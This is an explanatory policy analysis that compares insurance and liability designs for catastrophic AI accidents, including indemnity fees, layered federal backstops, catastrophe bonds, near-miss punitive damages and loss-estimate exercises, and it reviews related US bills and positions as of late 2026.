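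The survey payments encourage honesty only if the experts expect most others to be honest and have nothing else at stake. A developer that could save $50 million in fees by answering "low" won't care about a small survey payment. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee. Under the second remedy, a developer could exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees without raising its own. Trout wants independent experts to make up most of the panel, which would limit the effect of false answers in either direction.

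Collusion is harder to prevent. If a group of developers all answered "low" but predicted that almost everyone would answer "high", they would make "low" look surprisingly common and earn a bonus for lying. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers and a ban on private surveys of the experts just before the official one.

Even without collusion, the rule rewards experts for reporting what they believe, whether or not they are right. If they all rely on the same few studies, the survey will repeat those studies' mistakes. In the $1 trillion example, the fee would be $10 million if the experts settled on a 1 in 100,000 chance and $1 billion if they settled on 1 in 1,000. Trout acknowledges that the mechanism needs more testing, although the available studies of it fit the theory.

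### Layers of private, industry and public money

Several other proposals copy the layered structure of the American nuclear scheme. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private liability insurance for developers of the most advanced models, a shared pool run by the industry, and federal reinsurance for rare extreme losses. Developers would have to meet safety conditions to be eligible, which Stetler considers more flexible than licensing.

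His pool would pay for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas reactor owners pay into the nuclear pool only after a very large accident. Frequent payouts would give insurers useful data. But careful developers would regularly pay for their rivals' mistakes unless contributions depended on each developer's record.

Trout and colleagues would make the middle layer a mutual insurer owned by the developers, much like the one Trout favoured in 2025. Its members would cover one another's catastrophes, and ordinary insurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money. The government would pay for losses above the mutual's limit and in return could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as those measuring how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

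One argument for acting early is that insurers may withdraw after a disaster. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They point to September 2001, when a lack of terrorism cover grounded airlines and halted large construction projects. By the estimate they cite, however, most of the economic loss after those attacks came from fear among consumers, which a backstop for insurers would do little to reduce.

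CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme but introduce it in stages. The government would collect data on AI incidents and map which losses insurers exclude before deciding how much federal cover to offer. CSIS suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It credits these amounts to Trout and colleagues, but they give $500 million as the private layer of the nuclear scheme and call the proportions in their diagram illustrative. The amounts are therefore better read as placeholders than as estimates of what AI accidents might cost.

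Some proposals focus less on extreme disasters. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* recommends a scheme modelled on the nuclear insurance scheme for uses such as health care and self-driving vehicles, where individual accidents would be much smaller.

### A $1 trillion loss in a layered scheme

Suppose a scheme has $0.5 billion of private insurance and a $20 billion industry pool, and covers only victims at home. After the $1 trillion disaster, the bill would divide like this:

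| Who pays | Harm at home | Harm abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | nothing |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | nothing |
| Treasury | $179.5 billion | nothing |
| Nobody | nothing | $800 billion |

The treasury would pay 90% of the domestic bill, or about $1,200 for each of 150 million taxpayers. If foreign victims had an equal claim on the private insurance and the pool, they would receive $16.4 billion. The treasury's domestic bill would then rise to $195.9 billion, and $783.6 billion of the harm abroad would remain uncompensated.

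With five developers in the pool, each would owe $4 billion. They might struggle to raise the money just after a disaster that had frightened away their customers and lenders. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this problem, but would take 20 years at $200 million per developer per year.

The effect on care depends on whether the law also caps the developer's liability, as the nuclear scheme does. If its liability ended with the layers and its insurance premium reflected its risk, the developer would count $4.5 billion as its own loss instead of the $50 billion the company is worth. The precaution would then save it $225,000 a year instead of $2.5 million. The other four developers would save another $800,000 a year between them, which might justify inspecting their rival but wouldn't cover the cost of the precaution.

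The treasury could charge the developer a fee for the federal layer. A fair fee would be about $18 million a year, and the precaution would halve it. The developer would then save about $9.2 million in total, still less than the precaution's $15 million cost, because the fee excludes harm to victims abroad.

### Bonds that pay out after an AI disaster

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would put up the money in advance, as they do with bonds for tornado damage, but AI developers would pay for the cover rather than a reinsurer doing so.

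Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top as a reward, which makes the yearly payment 10% to 14% of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of the loss in the $1 trillion example.

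Developers would pay $50 million a year for $500 million of cover, five times the expected loss of $10 million. A company worth $50 billion could survive a $500 million loss without insurance, so it would have little reason to buy the bonds voluntarily. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make them compulsory.

Each developer's payment would include a surcharge that depended on an independent index of its safety practices. At first, the savings from a lower surcharge would not cover the cost of the precaution, because even a developer that paid nothing would save only $10 million a year. If the market reached $5 billion at the same prices, each developer would pay about $100 million, and a 15% discount would cover the cost.

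An AI disaster would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors could lose money on both their catastrophe bonds and their shares. They could offset this by betting against the shares. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they couldn't assess the bonds. Trout and colleagues note that developers know far more about the risk than investors do, and that someone would have to pay for a costly assessment before selling a bond. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

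### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also proposed in 2024 that courts order developers to pay punitive damages when a model does limited harm in a way that could have become a catastrophe. These damages would go beyond the victim's loss to reflect the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of a near miss, and each near miss has a 1% chance of becoming the $1 trillion disaster. A court would charge the developer 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, for each near miss. The developer can afford this. Its expected bill is $100 million a year, which equals the expected harm to the world. If the precaution halved the number of near misses, it would save the developer $50 million a year.

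The result depends on what share of near misses become disasters, which the court would have to guess. If it guessed 0.1%, it would charge $1 billion, and the precaution would save only $5 million a year. If it guessed 10%, it would charge $100 billion, twice what the developer owns. A jury considering the attack on Hugging Face would have to estimate how likely such an intrusion was to end in catastrophe, with almost no similar cases to guide it.

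Trout expects such estimates to vary widely, and thinks developers might see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than improving safety. He also warns that punitive awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be acceptable. A $10 billion award for an intrusion that caused $10 million in damage would be 1,000 times the actual damages.

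Near-miss damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which would deprive insurers and regulators of the data they need. And some disasters may happen without an earlier near miss for which a court could award damages.

### Loss estimates without any cover

Carpenter and colleagues propose a more modest step, an AI version of the yearly exercise in which insurers estimate the cost of a hypothetical terrorist attack. The exercise wouldn't insure anyone, so it wouldn't encourage carelessness. It might make developers or regulators more careful if it revealed a weakness they could fix.

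They argue that existing AI war games describe disasters without systematically estimating their costs. Insurers have the staff and models to make those estimates, but many would probably take part in war games only if the government required it. An estimated 700 or more companies took part in the 2017 terrorism exercise, compared with 57 in Lloyd's 2023 scenario exercises.

The government would need to ask insurers to estimate the whole loss from an AI disaster, not just their own claims. If most policies excluded AI losses, an insurer could truthfully report that a disaster would cost it almost nothing. The whole loss would include harm to uninsured people and to people abroad, which insurers have less practice estimating. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters might spread across the world and trigger one another, so the exercise might have to become much larger than the current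 one. It would still cost little compared with a backstop, and it could supply some of the estimates that CSIS wants before Congress sets the size of a federal layer.

### Where the designs differ

| Design | Who sets the price | Likely dispute | Victims abroad | Subsidy to developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trout's indemnity | The government, from expert estimates | How high the fee should be | Undecided | None if the fee is accurate |
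| Layered scheme | Insurers, the pool and Congress | Whether the event qualifies for federal money | Only if the law includes them | Yes, if liability is limited and the federal layer is free |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, with a safety index | Whether the event meets the bond's terms | Depends on the terms | None |
| Near-miss damages | Courts | How close the disaster came | A court could count them | None |
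| Yearly loss estimates | Nobody | How realistic the scenario is | Insurers could estimate their losses | None |

Disputes over what counts as a covered event can last for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers said the losses fell under an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. To avoid such disputes, CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides.

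A definition could still leave hard cases. If a criminal used a model to shut down a power grid, the developer might blame the criminal, while the victims might blame the model's weak safeguards. Bonds could avoid some of these arguments by paying when AI losses across the industry passed a set amount, whoever was responsible. But a developer's safety record would then matter less. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a technical measurement triggers the transfer of the money into a separate account, and a court later confirms who should receive it.

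The size of the subsidy depends mainly on who pays for the top layer. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, but say the nuclear scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. An AI scheme could resemble either one, depending on how much Congress charged for the backstop.

If a disaster would kill everyone, only payments made beforehand can affect behaviour. Trout's fee, the surcharge on a bond and near-miss damages could all do this, but setting them would require a price for extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The charge for a training run would also depend on its chance of causing extinction, and surveys cannot reliably distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. At one in a million, the charge would be $80 billion, which would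 amount to a ban. At one in a billion, it would be $80 million, which a large developer could easily pay.

### The case for having no backstop

If Abraham and Sharkey are right that private insurers will learn to cover AI, a federal scheme may be unnecessary. CSIS replies that the backstop would then never pay out and so would cost nothing. But the promise of a backstop can affect behaviour even if nobody claims on it. In the layered example, limiting the developer's liability would protect $45.5 billion of its assets, a benefit worth about $4.5 million a year. The developer might then take less care or train a model it would otherwise have considered too risky.

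Congress could instead wait for a disaster, help the victims and then sue the developer for everything it owned. The victims might receive as much as they would under a backstop, although later and with less certainty. The developer would still risk losing its full $50 billion.

Trout argues that the government will end up paying anyway, so it should charge developers in advance. This is a good argument for the fee but a weaker one for the indemnity. Trout says his scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it imposes on others. Congress could collect such a tax without promising to pay the developer's damages. If a developer's expected harm were $100 million a year and it already expected to lose $5 million of that through lawsuits, a $95 million tax would make it account for the full amount.

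A layered scheme might also protect the largest developers from competition. A new company might be unable to promise $4 billion to the pool, and the members of a mutual could set safety conditions that their smaller rivals couldn't afford. Exempting small developers would help, but their models could still do great harm.

Without a backstop, the country would be less prepared if insurers suddenly withdrew cover after a disaster. Congress passed the terrorism insurance scheme more than a year after the 2001 attacks, and businesses that needed cover to borrow money couldn't easily wait that long. A law that required insurers to offer AI cover but promised federal money only for losses above a very high threshold might prevent some of that disruption at a smaller cost to taxpayers. But insurers might respond by charging prices that few customers would pay.

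### Bills and official positions by December 2026

No bill to create a backstop for AI accidents is known to have reached Congress by early December 2026. Lawmakers were instead working to extend the terrorism insurance scheme. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June to extend it through 2034, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The bill would require a public notice within 30 days of the start of a review and, from 2029, double the minimum loss the Treasury can certify to $10 million. Those changes might speed up a decision after a cyberattack, but the scheme still wouldn't cover accidents. By late September the Senate had passed its own seven-year extension, but the two chambers still had to agree on thresholds, according to Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026).

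The main AI safety proposals focused on prevention. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, undergo audits and write plans for severe risks (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senators were also discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions, which the commerce secretary could enforce by demanding proof and sending auditors. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) said this was unlikely to become law because President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough.

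A backstop could borrow the harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government ask a judge to block a model only if the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A backstop with these thresholds would leave most ordinary AI losses to private insurers.

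Other lawmakers wanted developers to face more liability. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would allow strict liability claims against developers and cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Grande (2026) reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that a bipartisan group of senators called in September for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. If either idea became law, developers would need more insurance than the market now offers, and they might have a stronger reason to ask Congress for a backstop.

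China has taken a different approach, which aims to speed up the use of new technology. CSIS reports that guidelines issued in March 2026 call for a national risk reserve to support insurance for priority technologies, starting with pilot zones around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. A state-controlled insurer already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed copyright or damaged someone's reputation, but these losses are much smaller than the catastrophes that the American proposals address.
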